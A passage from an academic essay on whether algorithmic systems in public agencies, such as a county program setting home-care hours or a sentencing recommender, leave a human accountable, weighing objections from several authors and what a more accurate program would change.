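- Humans wrote the framework within which the system operates. Engin and colleagues answer that this is not enough when a case calls for a judgement the framework could not anticipate.
- A second AI system could check the first. They answer that this makes the chain longer without bringing it to a human.
- Algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge, as Coglianese and Lehr argue. They accept this, but answer that it improves what the system does and does not supply anyone to answer for it.

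These replies better support the claim that a human must answer for the decision than the claim that a human must be present when it is made. Under the *Carltona* principle, British ministers answer for officials' decisions that they never saw. The official adds judgement, but the chain of accountability would lead to the minister even without it. Engin and colleagues can plausibly say that an unforeseen case needs someone to judge it on the spot, but this is a reason to keep people for unforeseen cases, which may be a small share of the decisions in their core.

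The core is also very broad. A £100 penalty for a late tax return involves coercive power, but few people would insist that an official consider each one. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out the core's boundary in particular fields.

Engin and colleagues recognize that keeping a human present becomes harder as systems improve. Suppose a system gets 999 decisions in 1,000 right. An official who overruled ten of the 1,000 would be wrong at least nine times, so she would soon learn to agree with the system, and her presence would mean little. Engin and colleagues say institutions must be designed to prevent this, which better technology can't do. They acknowledge that good design also depends on staff being willing to challenge the system, but they do not say how an agency could keep them willing.

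They also argue that the chain has to lead to the right elected body, not just any elected body. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, for example, but the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices that apply to AI used there. A Scottish patient could trace a system to an elected government and still find that that government isn't the one responsible for her hospital. They add that someone at an agency must monitor the overall pattern of its decisions, though nobody has to be present at each one. Each of the county's 5,000 awards might look reasonable on its own while together they moved care from villages to towns.

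### What a better system would change

Suppose the county buys a much better program. A panel of experienced nurses agrees with it in 99 cases out of 100. Independent tests confirm that the explanations it produces match how it reached its decisions. When the council changes its priorities, the awards change the next day. Some of the objections would then be much weaker.

| Objection | Effect of the better program |
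|---|---|
| Agencies give up expertise and flexibility (Calo and Citron) | Mostly answered, if staff can still tell when it fails |
| Citizens cannot understand, take part in or challenge decisions (Dorfman and Harel) | Largely answered, if the council lets residents help set the priorities |
| The community cannot see how officials use their power (Lazar) | Answered if the county publishes the tests and overall results |
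| Officials stop learning from each other (Frost) | Remains if nobody on the staff meets residents |
| Software cannot defer to citizens (Dorfman and Harel) | Remains |
| The chain of authorisation must end in a human (Engin and colleagues) | Remains, but the county can name someone who answers for the awards |

Stone and Mittelstadt's objection is not in the table because it applies to people as well as machines. It applies to the nurses, the old program and the better program.

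The objection about deference survives because it does not depend on how well software performs. For home care, that also makes it rather weak. The council deferred to residents when it set the priorities, the program applies them, and an official can correct the result. If the woman now gets the 26 hours she needs, it is hard to see how she is worse off because no nurse set aside her own opinions to decide the case. If she gets too few, she needs an appeal that works, and a deferential nurse would not replace it.

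The objection is much stronger for criminal punishment, where Dorfman and Harel began. Suppose a program recommends four years in prison for a burglar, exactly what the best judge would have chosen. If a judge considers the case, agrees and passes the sentence, someone with the standing to do so has condemned the burglary on the community's behalf. If the sentence appears on a courtroom screen without a judge considering it, the burglar loses the same four years, but it is doubtful that anyone has condemned what he did. Parliament condemned burglary in general by making it a crime, but it did not judge his case. A county could accept this objection for its criminal courts and still let a program set hours of care.
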